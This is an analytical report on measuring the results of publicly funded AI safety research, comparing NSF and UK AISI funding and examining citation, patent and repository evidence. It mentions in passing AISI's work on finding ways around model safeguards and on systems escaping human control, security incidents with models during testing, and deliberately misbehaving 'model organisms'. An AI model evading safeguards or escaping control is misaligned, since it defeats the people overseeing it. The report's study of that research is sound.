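# Evaluating publicly funded AI safety research: measures beyond patents and citations

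## What governments fund as AI safety research and how research is usually judged

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Capability research aims to make them do more, or do it better or more cheaply, though a single project can do some of both. In 2023, the United States and the United Kingdom both set up dedicated public funding for safety research. Governments that fund research eventually have to say what the money achieved.

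Evaluators of public research usually start by counting patents and citations. These counts are easy to collect, but a common complaint is that they suit AI safety badly. The main alternative is to assess a research organization's intellectual capital, which includes how good its people are, where they go next, what tools remain when they leave, and who works with the organization. Most methods for measuring intellectual capital were developed for science in general, so findings about university research or AI research as a whole may not apply to AI safety.

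### What the money pays for

The clearest American case is a grant programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much university science. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two fiscal years, with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. A "learning-enabled system" is any system with machine learning built in, whether in a hospital tool or a drone. Universities and non-profit research bodies could apply for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if they also promised to experiment on a real system.

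When funding safety research, NSF excluded proposals that would raise safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better ordinary performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks. Without that rule, almost any capability project could have applied, since a more accurate system also makes fewer dangerous mistakes. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries.

NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. Most concern physical machines and systems, such as robots, self-driving cars and power grids. Only a couple clearly deal with generative AI, including a Harvard project on mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. This emphasis goes back to the programme's origins. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025),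 NSF created the programme because of worries about robotics and automatic control. The report also describes safety as less well defined for chatbots, where its meaning depends on context.

The programme is now closed. NSF has archived the call, and the programme appears to have no dedicated successor. NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), the call for a broad computing programme known as Future CoRe, replaced three earlier calls, but not the safety call. Future CoRe is far larger, with an estimated budget of $280 million according to a New Jersey Institute of Technology funding notice, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*. If American safety researchers now apply to general programmes of this kind, an evaluator can no longer find their projects by programme name and has to read the grants to decide which ones are about safety.

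Britain has put most of its effort into research inside government. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, employs its own technical staff, many of them hired from companies and universities. The institute describes itself in *Our Research Agenda* as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, before and after release, and look for ways to reduce the risks. They had built more than 80 automated tests for cyberattack abilities alone by the time they wrote the agenda, and they also run sessions in which human experts try to get as much help from a model as they can. They also study criminal misuse, manipulation of people, and systems that escape human control.

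AISI's definition of safety is broader than NSF's. A project on stopping criminals from misusing a chatbot is ordinary work for AISI, but NSF's rule against research on adversaries might well have excluded it. Any count of "publicly funded safety research" therefore depends on the definition used.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which it described as the cost of maintaining current operations. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), issued on 24 October, ministers promised an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reported the same sum as part of the Budget. The additional £120 million is half of the £240 million DSIT had planned for the four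 years from 2026/27, but the Treasury's entry on AISI gave no spending period, so the annual increase cannot yet be calculated.

In July 2026, the UK government announced in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office and that other departments would take over DSIT's functions. Anyone tracking the institute's spending over time will have to look in a different department's accounts after the move.

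The AI Security Institute (AISI) also funds outside research, and puts its grant funding at more than £15 million. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund under the institute, with grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Some public money now also goes through international grant funds, such as the Alignment Project, which AISI leads. Part of this grant money may come out of the institute's own budget, so adding the grants to that budget could count some money twice.

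The form of funding affects what an evaluator can later see. A university grant usually produces papers and trained students. Government staff may write their most important findings for a few officials, and AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. An international fund pools money from several funders, each of whom may want to claim credit for the result.

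### From grant to effect

Evaluators usually describe research as a chain. Inputs, meaning money and people's time, go into a project, which produces outputs such as papers or software. An outcome is a change the outputs cause, and the impact is the eventual effect on society. A diagram of this chain is called a logic model.

One of the 11 NSF projects, CRASH at the University of Virginia, shows how this works. Its researchers set out to stress-test existing self-driving software with driving scenarios that are rare but realistic, and then to improve the software so that it does not fail the same way again. The inputs are the grant, which the programme's rules cap at $1.5 million, and the team's working hours. The outputs would be the testing framework, the papers describing it and the students who learned to build it. If a carmaker then ran the scenarios on its own software and repaired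 a fault that it would otherwise have shipped, that would be an outcome. The impact would be the people whom that car does not hit. (NSF has announced only what the team intends to do, so every step after the grant is an illustration.)

Patents enter this chain at the output stage, if the university claims the method as an invention. Citations come slightly later, because they show that other researchers noticed the paper and perhaps used it. Neither count includes the carmaker's repair. An engineer who downloads a set of test scenarios and fixes a fault has no reason to write a paper about it, and may not be allowed to.

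The same person can appear in the chain more than once. A doctoral student on the project is an input while the grant pays for her time, and an output when she finishes. If she then takes a job at the carmaker, she may bring about the outcome herself, using know-how that no paper contains. Evaluators can trace some of these people through UMETRICS, a database built from the administrative records of US universities.

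These difficulties are not specific to AI. The US National Research Council, part of the National Academies, studied the returns on all federally funded research, and Congress particularly wanted to know whether metrics could capture the transfer of discoveries into products. *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014), the Council's report, concluded that counts of publications and patents are not the best way to determine what research does for society. It said that knowledge moves through many informal channels, "perhaps most importantly through people", and in many directions between universities and industry. The report also found limits in other methods. Case studies show the context of a discovery but seldom prove that a given piece of research led to it, and real projects do not follow the sequence set out in a logic model.

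Putting a money value on the results does not avoid these problems. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending generates £8 of net benefits in the long run, which would imply £528 million from AISI's £66 million. But the £8 is an average over all kinds of public research, so the total would be the same whatever AISI had studied. The National Research Council thought it generally a mistake to apply companies' rate-of-return methods to government research. A company invests to make money and collects the proceeds, whereas most federal research produces public goods that nobody sells, so there is no price to put into the calculation. Safety from AI accidents is also a public good, so it has no market price either.

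Funders know that spending is a poor measure of achievement. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, says in *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* that its new approach "prioritises outcomes over inputs". This approach is hard to apply to safety research, where the most important outcome is often a harm that did not happen.

### Why prevented harm is hard to see

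Suppose AISI finds a way around a model's safeguards and tells the developer, who closes the gap, and no attack using that model follows. The repair may have prevented one, but it is also possible that nobody was planning an attack or that the attackers used a different model. None of these possibilities leaves evidence that would distinguish it from the others.

To choose between them, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without the grant (the counterfactual). For example, if the Virginia team would have built the same testing framework with a carmaker's money, the public grant added very little, however good the framework is. The National Research Council noted that logic models tend to leave this out.

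Attribution, or deciding how much each factor contributed to a result, is a separate problem. If one of the 11 NSF projects prevents an accident, taxpayers and the philanthropic partners both deserve some of the credit, and there is no obvious way to divide it.

Statistics can help show whether a common harm has been reduced. A company whose vehicles have thousands of minor collisions a year can compare the rate before and after a software change. This comparison doesn't work for rare disasters. For example, a type of AI accident might have a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year, and a research programme might cut that chance to 1 in 200. The probability of ten years without an accident is about 90% (0.99^10) if the programme did nothing and about 95% (0.995^10) if it halved the risk. Ten years without an accident are therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if the research succeeded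 as if it did nothing. A ratio of 20 would require almost 600 years without an accident, and one would very probably happen in that time even at the lower risk. These numbers are invented, but the same difficulty applies to any harm that is both rare and serious.

Failures, on the other hand, are easy to see. In *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, published in The Straits Times, the news agency AFP reported the extra £120 million for AISI and mentioned, as background, security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. If a researcher had prevented another such incident, AFP would have had no event to report.

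Evaluators therefore rely instead on indirect measures from earlier in the chain. NSF, for example, counts its programme as a success if developers of future systems can explain informally why a system is safe to deploy in unpredictable surroundings, and can back the explanation with rigorous evidence that the system meets a precise specification. An evaluator could check this outcome by asking developers, without waiting to see whether a disaster occurs. The answers would not show, however, whether NSF's grants were the reason developers could give them.

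### Patents, citations and intellectual capital

The first complaint about the usual measures is that researchers rarely patent safety results. This is plausible because a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, while a safety method does most good when every developer uses it. Much of what AISI produces, such as the finding that a certain model can help with a cyberattack, is also not an invention. But a university might patent a device that monitors a robot and intervenes when it misbehaves, which is roughly what a Princeton team in the NSF programme proposed to develop, so the complaint may hold for only part of the field. A low patent count would also be ambiguous, since a team may have no patents because it gives its work away or because nobody wants that work.

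The second complaint is that citation counts favour capability work. The usual argument is that a technique for improving models is useful to almost everyone who builds them, so more people will cite it than will cite a method for detecting one kind of failure. If so, a funder that ranked projects by citations would unintentionally drift towards capability work. The argument is plausible, but it is a guess about how researchers behave. Safety could instead be a fashionable subject whose papers attract more citations than their usefulness justifies. Evaluators can use publication records to find out which guess is closer to the truth.

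Intellectual capital means the non-financial assets of a research body, which evaluators usually divide into three parts. Human capital is the researchers' knowledge and skill, such as an AISI cyber specialist's ability to get more out of a model than the automated tests do. Structural capital is what stays when people leave, such as AISI's 80-odd automated cyber tests. Relational capital is the body's working ties with other organisations, such as those with AI companies that allow AISI to test models before release.

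Funders sometimes aim for these assets directly. NSF wanted its programme to create a community of researchers, which is a form of relational capital. In February 2025, investigators from the programme met a wider group of safety researchers for a day at the University of Pennsylvania, and Alur and colleagues wrote up the new research agenda that resulted. A citation count would include references to their report but not any collaborations that began at the meeting.

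Still, intellectual capital comes early in the chain. It describes what a research body can do, and its people can use their skills for work other than safety. A student trained on a public grant for AI safety may spend the rest of her career on capability work, and a simple count of trained researchers would still include her as a success.

Such counts are also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. If NSF renewed grants according to how many students took jobs at AI companies, professors would have good reason to recruit students who already planned to work there, and the number would rise without any AI system becoming safer.

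## Citation records: does safety work score lower than capability work?

If citation counts favour capability work, safety papers should collect fewer citations than other AI papers. On average they collect more.

The main evidence comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO publishes summary figures for research fields, drawn from a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. In 2024, its *The state of global AI safety research* reported an average of 33 citations per AI safety article, compared with 16 per AI article overall. A 2025 update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reported averages of 28 and 16.

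The drop from 33 to 28 probably reflects a larger share of recent articles rather than less interest in safety. The 2024 figures cover about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. The update covers about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with an especially large jump in output in 2023. Articles from 2023 had had little time to collect citations, so they lowered the average.

ETO later extended its data to articles from 2019 to 2024, as described in its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The new tables give averages by country, which allows a fairer comparison. The table below compares ETO's figures for safety articles with its figures for all AI articles, for the nine countries that appear in both top-ten lists.

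| Country | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 1.42 |
| Canada | 39.8 | 30.0 | 1.33 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 1.11 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 1.59 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 | 1.19 |
| France | 32.0 | 22.0 | 1.45 |
| Japan | 26.9 | 13.9 | 1.94 |
| Italy | 25.5 | 22.5 | 1.13 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 | 1.14 |

Part of safety's overall lead comes from where its authors work. Americans contributed to 21% of the safety articles but only 14% of the AI articles, while Chinese authors contributed to 12% and 25%. American articles receive more citations than Chinese ones in both groups. Comparing articles within a country removes this effect, and safety still leads in all nine countries, though only by about a tenth in the UK.

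The raw averages may understate safety articles' citation lead, because safety articles are probably younger on average and have had less time to collect citations. American output of safety articles grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 35% for American AI articles in general, and the gap in growth was wider in China.

At several large companies, however, safety articles averaged fewer citations than AI articles overall. Meta's safety articles averaged 70.5 citations, compared with 112.2 for all its AI articles. Safety averages were also lower at Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and Baidu, but higher at Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba.

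A bigger difficulty is that ETO compares safety with all AI research, most of which is not capability work in the sense that worries safety researchers. About a tenth of it applies AI to medicine. The State Grid Corporation of China contributed to 1,834 AI articles, which averaged 10.4 citations and are presumably more about running power grids than improving language models. Safety papers could easily receive more citations than such work and still receive fewer than papers on training methods for large models.

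### What counts as a safety article

No official list of safety papers exists, so CSET staff helped ETO write a definition. ETO counts research as safety research if it focuses on making AI systems do what their makers intend in real use, with few harmful side effects. Topics that normally qualify include robustness (coping with hostile or unusual inputs), explaining a system's outputs, alignment with human values and intentions, unwanted bias, monitoring, and testing.

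ETO's count normally excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, and NSF has a similar rule against safety as a by-product of better performance. ETO also normally excludes research agendas, so it would probably not count the one that Alur and colleagues wrote after the NSF workshop, even though that agenda came out of a safety programme.

Under another of ETO's rules, an article is less likely to count as safety research if it relies mainly on higher scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Articles excluded this way stay in the comparison group. The rule therefore makes safety research look better if most of these articles describe small improvements that few people cite, and worse if they include many famous papers.

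To apply the definition, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the original label 75% of the time, according to ETO's *Documentation*. ETO then wrote 83 labelling rules, most of them searches for particular words or dates, and used the rules to train a statistical model that sorted the remaining articles.

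ETO tested the model on hand-labelled articles. Of the articles the model classified as safety research, 73.1% were correct (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the safety articles in the set (its recall). More than a quarter of the "safety articles" may therefore be something else. The true share of errors is probably higher, because the hand-labelled set drew partly on safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety papers are much more common than in AI research as a whole.

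However, these errors do not necessarily explain safety's lead. Suppose the 73.1% precision held everywhere and the false alarms averaged 16 citations, like other AI articles. The genuine safety articles would then have to average about 32 citations to produce the overall average of 28, so their lead would be larger than it appears. For the genuine articles to average only 16, the false alarms would have to average about 61. This seems unlikely, though a model that relies on keywords could pick up some famous general papers.

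A broad definition also brings in work that a particular funder would not pay for. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for safety research in groups of papers linked by citations. They used keywords to find candidate groups and discarded any in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant, leaving eight groups with 15,197 papers in total. The largest group had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail, such as a stop sign with small stickers that cause software to read it as a speed limit sign. One early paper on the subject already had more than 6,000 citations.

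If an evaluator compared NSF's projects with "AI safety" in general, the comparison group would include this popular subject, which the programme excluded under its rule against research on adversaries.

### Why the average can mislead

Suppose nine safety papers have 5 citations each and a tenth has 235. Their average is 28 citations, but their median, the middle value when the papers are ordered by citations, is 5. If ten other AI papers have 16 citations each, the safety papers have a higher average, even though nine of them have fewer citations than any of the other AI papers.

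The papers are invented, but real citation counts are also very uneven. ETO separately lists top-cited articles, the most-cited 10% of articles from each publication year. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, of which 1,643 were top-cited and averaged 235.3 citations. This means about 14% of the American safety articles hold about 68% of the citations.

Excluding the top-cited articles, the same figures give an average of about 18 citations for American safety articles and about 10.5 for American AI articles overall. Safety's lead therefore does not depend entirely on a few highly cited articles, at least in the United States. But 18 is an average, and the typical safety article in that group may have far fewer citations.

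This problem is worse for a funder with a small portfolio. One highly cited paper could account for most of the citations to NSF's 11 projects. If that paper came out a year later, or if another team published the idea first, the programme would look like a failure by citation count despite having funded nearly the same work.

### Working out a field-normalised score

Comparing raw counts is also unfair to new papers and to those in small fields. A field-normalised score is meant to correct for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year. A commercial version described in Science Editor also adjusts for publication type, because review articles tend to collect more citations than ordinary papers.

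If a safety paper from 2022 has 30 citations and the average AI paper from that year has 20, the safety paper's score is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, meaning it has 50% more citations than the average. A safety paper from 2025 with only 6 citations would also score 1.5 if the average for that year is 4, so it is doing just as well for its age.

The score depends heavily on the choice of field. If the evaluator compared the 2022 paper with other safety papers, and those averaged 40 citations, its score would fall from well above average to 0.75, which is well below average.

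Treating safety as its own field also makes it impossible to test the complaint that safety work scores lower than capability work. Scores are normalized so that the papers in each field and year average exactly 1. Safety papers would therefore average 1 even if capability papers received ten times as many citations. To compare the two, an evaluator has to put them in the same field.

Field-normalised scores do not remove the effect of a single highly cited paper either. Suppose the ten invented safety papers all came from a year in which the average AI paper had 16 citations. Nine would score about 0.3 and one would score about 14.7. Their average score would be 1.75, which looks impressive, but their median would be about 0.3.

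Percentiles handle this better because they record a paper's rank, not how many more citations it has than other papers. One of the ten papers would probably be in the top tenth for its year, as expected for an ordinary group of ten. ETO's database includes citation percentiles, but it calculates them against articles in every subject published that year. A safety paper's percentile therefore depends partly on how often papers in fields such as history and biology are cited.

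### How much AI research is about safety

The definition also affects how big the field appears to be. ETO put safety at about 2% of AI research in both 2024 and 2025. Its newest tables imply about 3%, if each total is calculated from the number of American articles and their share of it.

A separate count covers papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026 and classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety papers. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019, when there were nine, to 8.3% in 2026. (The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which has not yet taken place this year.)

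The conference count defines safety more narrowly than ETO does. It separately categorizes work on fairness, truthfulness, reliability and explainability, much of which ETO would treat as safety. This should lower the safety share, but the conference figure is 8.3% and ETO's is 2% because the conference count divides by papers from three selective venues, while ETO divides by nearly two million English-language articles of every kind. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that safety research has quadrupled.

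The conference count points to a gap in the citation record, though neither share shows whether safety work gets the citations it deserves. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about control, the study of how to limit the damage an AI system could do if it worked against its operators. Safety researchers publish much of their work as workshop papers, reports and blog posts. Databases may miss this work or the citations to it, so a low count can depend more on where a team publishes than on whether anyone read the results. AISI's confidential findings are an extreme case, since outsiders cannot cite them at all.

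### Who collects the citations

Even if safety papers are cited often on average, the citations may go to people whom governments do not fund. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The researchers collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. Universities contributed to 795 of these and companies to 383.

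Many AI papers have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations. Otherwise, a company could claim full credit for a university project that one of its employees had contributed to.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Google DeepMind also published more safety papers than any of the universities, but the other two companies did not dominate in number of papers. The companies' lead in citations came mostly from work on alignment and testing models, while universities did better on ethics and bias.

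Strauss and colleagues also report an average of 78 citations for company papers and 22 for university papers, but these figures cover all generative AI research, not safety papers alone. After adjusting for topic, they found that company papers were still more likely to be among the 1% with the most citations, with a chance of up to about 9%, compared with less than 2% for university papers.

A single paper can greatly change an organization's average. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data was missing about 13,000 citations to a well-known OpenAI paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training language models with human feedback. In their data, all of OpenAI's generative AI work had 17,709 citations over the equivalent of 64 papers. Adding the missing 13,000 would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to roughly 480 citations per paper.

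The companies have more computing power, can study models before anyone else, and make products that many researchers use. Any of these advantages could explain their lead, but none measures how much a paper reduces harm. A university team with a government grant could do excellent work and still look weak beside OpenAI, so comparing it with other university teams would be fairer.

Funding data are also available, but only for AI research in general. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using the funding acknowledged in them. Its citation comparison covers 2018 to 2022.

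| Acknowledged funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The mean citation counts are three to five times the medians, so a typical AI paper has far fewer citations than the mean. Industry-funded papers have the highest mean and median. But the median for publicly funded papers is more than four times that for papers with no acknowledged funding, so public funding is not associated with a poor citation record.

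This does not show that grants produce citations, because funders try to choose strong teams that might have written widely cited papers without the grant. Some authors also forget to acknowledge their funders. Gnewuch and Ruas found a weak correlation (0.133) between type of funding and citations. They interpret this to mean that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

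Their best-known comparison is also less clear than it looks. They report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with no funding. They calculated each percentage by dividing a group's h-index by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each. For industry this gives 570 ÷ 4,801, or about 12%, and for public and non-profit funders it gives 893 ÷ 25,190, or about 4%.

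The threshold for a "high-impact" paper was 570 citations for industry-funded papers but 893 for publicly funded ones. An h-index also tends to grow more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing the h-index by the number of papers favours small groups. The medians are a better basis for comparison.

Gnewuch and Ruas also asked whether company-funded researchers mainly cite one another, which would inflate their citation counts. They found such a preference, but it was only 2% above the average for papers with other kinds of funding. Papers with public funding, and those with none, favoured their own group even more strongly, so this preference is a poor explanation for industry's lead.

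A better explanation may be that companies release widely used tools. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of Meta's paper on PyTorch, a software library for machine learning. Researchers may cite the paper simply because they used the library. Such papers might also help explain why Meta's AI articles in general have a higher citation average than its safety articles.

Citation counts also depend on when they are taken. In the same study, citations most often went to papers that were two years old, so an evaluation on the day a four-year safety grant ended would count citations to its last papers well before they peaked.

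### Safety work that also improves products

The evidence so far counts against the claim that safety papers receive fewer citations because they are about safety. It does not rule out the narrower complaint that, even if safety papers do well on average, the citations go mainly to methods that also make AI systems more useful. In that case, research could drift towards capability work while still being called safety research.

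Learning from human feedback is the clearest example. People compare a language model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the original model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Toner and Acharya count this general type of research as safety work because it helps when a goal is too complicated to write as a formula. The instruction "be helpful but do not assist with crimes" is hard to program, but people can usually tell which of two answers follows it better.

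The same method turned language models into assistants that follow instructions, which is what customers wanted. A researcher who cites Ouyang and colleagues might be trying to prevent harmful answers, or she might be building a better shopping assistant. Both citations count the same. (Citations from patents and reuse of computer code would say more about practical use, but they are separate records.)

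A single famous paper cannot account for ETO's result. ETO's 2025 figures imply that 45,000 safety articles received about 540,000 more citations in total than the same number of average AI articles. It would take more than 40 papers with 13,000 citations each to make up that difference. A more plausible concern is that many moderately popular papers serve both safety and capability research. For example, the most-cited paper in Toner and Acharya's interpretability groups showed how to see what an image-recognition system was responding to, and used the technique to build a more accurate system.

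Similar doubts apply to the tests that researchers use to show progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined many language models' scores on standard ability tests into a single capability score for each model, giving the most weight to the tests that best separated strong models from weak ones. They then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark tracked this score. Several tracked it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Others did not, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to look less safe.

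The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. The models in the study are now more than two years old, so the exact correlations are out of date. The study also measured test scores rather than citations. But it shows how a paper could report a large improvement in "safety" that mostly reflects a more capable model, and then be cited as a safety paper.

If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, and it is reasonable to count this as a safety benefit even though it came with other improvements. But a public funder also has to consider what would have happened without the grant. Companies already have good reasons to make their models more capable, so they would probably have delivered this benefit anyway. The case for public money is stronger where scores on a safety test do not improve with general ability.

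### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to have matched safety papers with similar capability papers and compared their citations. ETO compares safety research with AI research as a whole. Gnewuch and Ruas do not separate safety papers from the rest. The calculation by Strauss and colleagues comes closest because it adjusts for a paper's topic, but they designed it to compare companies with universities.

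Much of the data for a matched study already exists. The public conference classification identifies more than 2,000 safety papers alongside tens of thousands of others from the same conferences. A researcher could pair each safety paper with a capability paper from the same conference and year, on the same type of model, by authors with similar past citation records and the same kind of employer. Comparing medians for the matched papers would prevent a few famous papers from skewing the result.

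She would need to run the comparison at least twice, once with methods such as learning from human feedback and once without them. If safety papers matched capability papers only when those methods were included, the careful version of the complaint would be right. Reading a sample of the passages in which other researchers cite the safety papers would also help, because a citation count doesn't show whether they used a method to make a system safer or only mentioned it in a list of earlier work.

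## Patents and code repositories: where safety research is used

Patents and shared code can be more direct evidence of practical use than citations, because they record attempts to turn research into products and tools.

### What a patent protects

A patent gives its owner exclusive rights for a limited time, and in return the owner must publish a detailed description of the invention. The rights cover only the patent's claims, which are precisely worded statements at the end of the document. The claims are almost always much narrower than the description, according to *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) by PatentVest, a patent research company. For example, a firm might describe a robot that avoids people but claim only one way of combining two of its sensors. A competitor could then build a robot that avoids people by another method without infringing the patent.

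Many safety results are poorly suited to patents. AISI's findings about what models can do are not inventions. A new way of testing a model might qualify, but the owner would struggle to detect a company using it privately. Negative results save other researchers from repeating the work, but nobody needs exclusive rights to a method that fails. Proofs are hard to patent because US courts treat mathematical formulas as abstract ideas and European law excludes mathematical methods as such. The Harvard team working on mathematical assurances for chatbots could at most patent a practical system that uses its mathematics.

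Companies earn large royalties from patents on some technical standards. For example, a phone has to send data exactly as the 5G standard prescribes, so its maker cannot avoid the patents involved. Kasap (2026), in *Exploring Patent Pools as a Regulatory Tool for Managing AI-Related Patents*, a study for the Japan Patent Office, expects fewer such patents on AI standards because developers can meet these standards in many ways. Researchers who release tools openly want other people to use them, and a licence fee would discourage that.

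Publishing first can also rule out a patent later. In the United States, inventors can apply up to a year after publishing, but in Europe they generally must apply before publishing. OpenAI published its work on learning from human feedback without patenting it, according to PatentVest, so nobody can now patent the basic method. That method helped create commercial chatbots, so the lack of a patent does not show that a safety technique has no practical use.

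The main exceptions are methods that make a product easier to sell. Kasap identified patents and applications meant to make automated vehicles and medical devices safer, as well as others on robustness, reducing bias and human oversight. The robot monitor that the Princeton team proposed to NSF would be another example. Such patents don't have to prevent others from using a safety method, because owners can license them cheaply or pool them. The US Department of Justice has approved a pool of university patents in fields that include automated vehicles.

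A funder that rewarded patents would therefore favour safety work with commercial value, which companies already have some reason to fund. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a report by the think tank IAPS, identified three areas where companies published little and seemed unlikely to gain more incentive to do so. These were safety by design, the safety of many AI systems acting together, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. Public money may add most in areas like these, where patents are least likely.

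### Counting safety patents

Nobody appears to have published a sound count of AI safety patents. Even AI patents in general are hard to count, because neither the US nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for them, according to *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026). Researchers identify them with software, and the totals depend on the method. Kasap gives a worldwide figure of 122,511 AI patents granted in 2023. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) gives 107,279 for 2025, which it calls an 83% rise in three years. Both figures can be right only if they use different definitions of an AI patent.

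The closest thing to a direct count is small and old. Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, searched US patents for the three phrases in the title and got 67 results. They rejected 30 as irrelevant, including patents that only contained wording like "responsible for AI", and later rejected another nine whose main claims were about something else, leaving 28. But an engineer patenting a collision monitor has no reason to write "ethical AI" in the application, so the search would miss many safety patents.

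Some published patent percentages are misleading. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) cites a Chinese research body's estimate that privacy accounted for 63% of the world's AI patents in April 2022, interpretability for 10% and fairness for 6%. If these figures were literally true, the three areas would make up 79% of all AI patents. The percentages probably refer to a smaller group of patents, and they can't be converted to counts without knowing the size of that group.

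Newer projects use better methods but don't measure safety specifically. *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 2.873 million patent texts from Chinese listed companies for "human-centric" inventions. This category is much broader than safety because it includes AI that helps employees do their jobs. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation from Academic Research* (2025) filtered patents by keyword and official technology code, used GPT-4 to judge from each title and abstract whether the patent was about AI, and then trained a smaller model on those answers. Researchers could count safety patents in the same way by replacing "AI" with a written definition of AI safety and checking a sample by hand.

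Until someone does, the claim that researchers rarely patent safety work rests on the reasoning above and on indirect evidence. According to IFI CLAIMS, OpenAI filed 27 US patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic filed seven, compared with 682 for Samsung and 671 for Google. Both companies publish highly cited safety research, but they file few patents on any kind of work, so their low totals are weak evidence that safety work in particular is rarely patented.

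PatentVest read all 69 of OpenAI's patent families (groups of filings on the same invention) and found none on alignment methods, though its own list includes a "training/scaling/safety" category. The count is also unreliable. OpenAI acquired 20 of the families by buying other companies, and the 69 families describe only about 35 distinct inventions. Applications also stay secret for about 18 months, so PatentVest's July 2026 analysis missed anything filed since early 2025.

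### Following papers into patents and repositories

An evaluator can also start from research papers and look for signs that someone used them. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) did this for "responsible AI", a field that overlaps with AI safety. They collected papers from leading computing venues and two AI ethics conferences, and added 57,754 papers because their code was public. They then kept only papers from 2015 to 2022 and removed surveys, tutorials and benchmarks, leaving 174,705.

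To find the responsible AI papers, the researchers chose 25 keywords, most of them from a risk management framework by the US standards agency NIST. Software turned each keyword and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and the researchers kept the 1% of papers closest to the keywords. They also describe dropping papers with fewer citations than years since publication. The final set has 1,747 papers, which is 1% of 174,705, so its size reflects the cut-off they chose, not how much responsible AI research exists.

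The researchers removed "safety", "security", "robustness" and "reliability" from the keywords because general AI papers often use these words. Removing benchmarks also excluded papers about new tests, which are a large part of safety research. The results are therefore mainly about fairness and privacy, and applying them to AI safety requires some guesswork.

Septiandri and colleagues next extracted the titles and author names of papers cited in 15 million US patents and matched them to their own list. For code, they used Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to repositories on GitHub, where programmers store and share software. They counted a paper if a patent cited it or a repository was linked to it.

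| Topic | Papers | Cited in a patent | Linked to a repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47.4%) |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (52.6%) |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (41.5%) |
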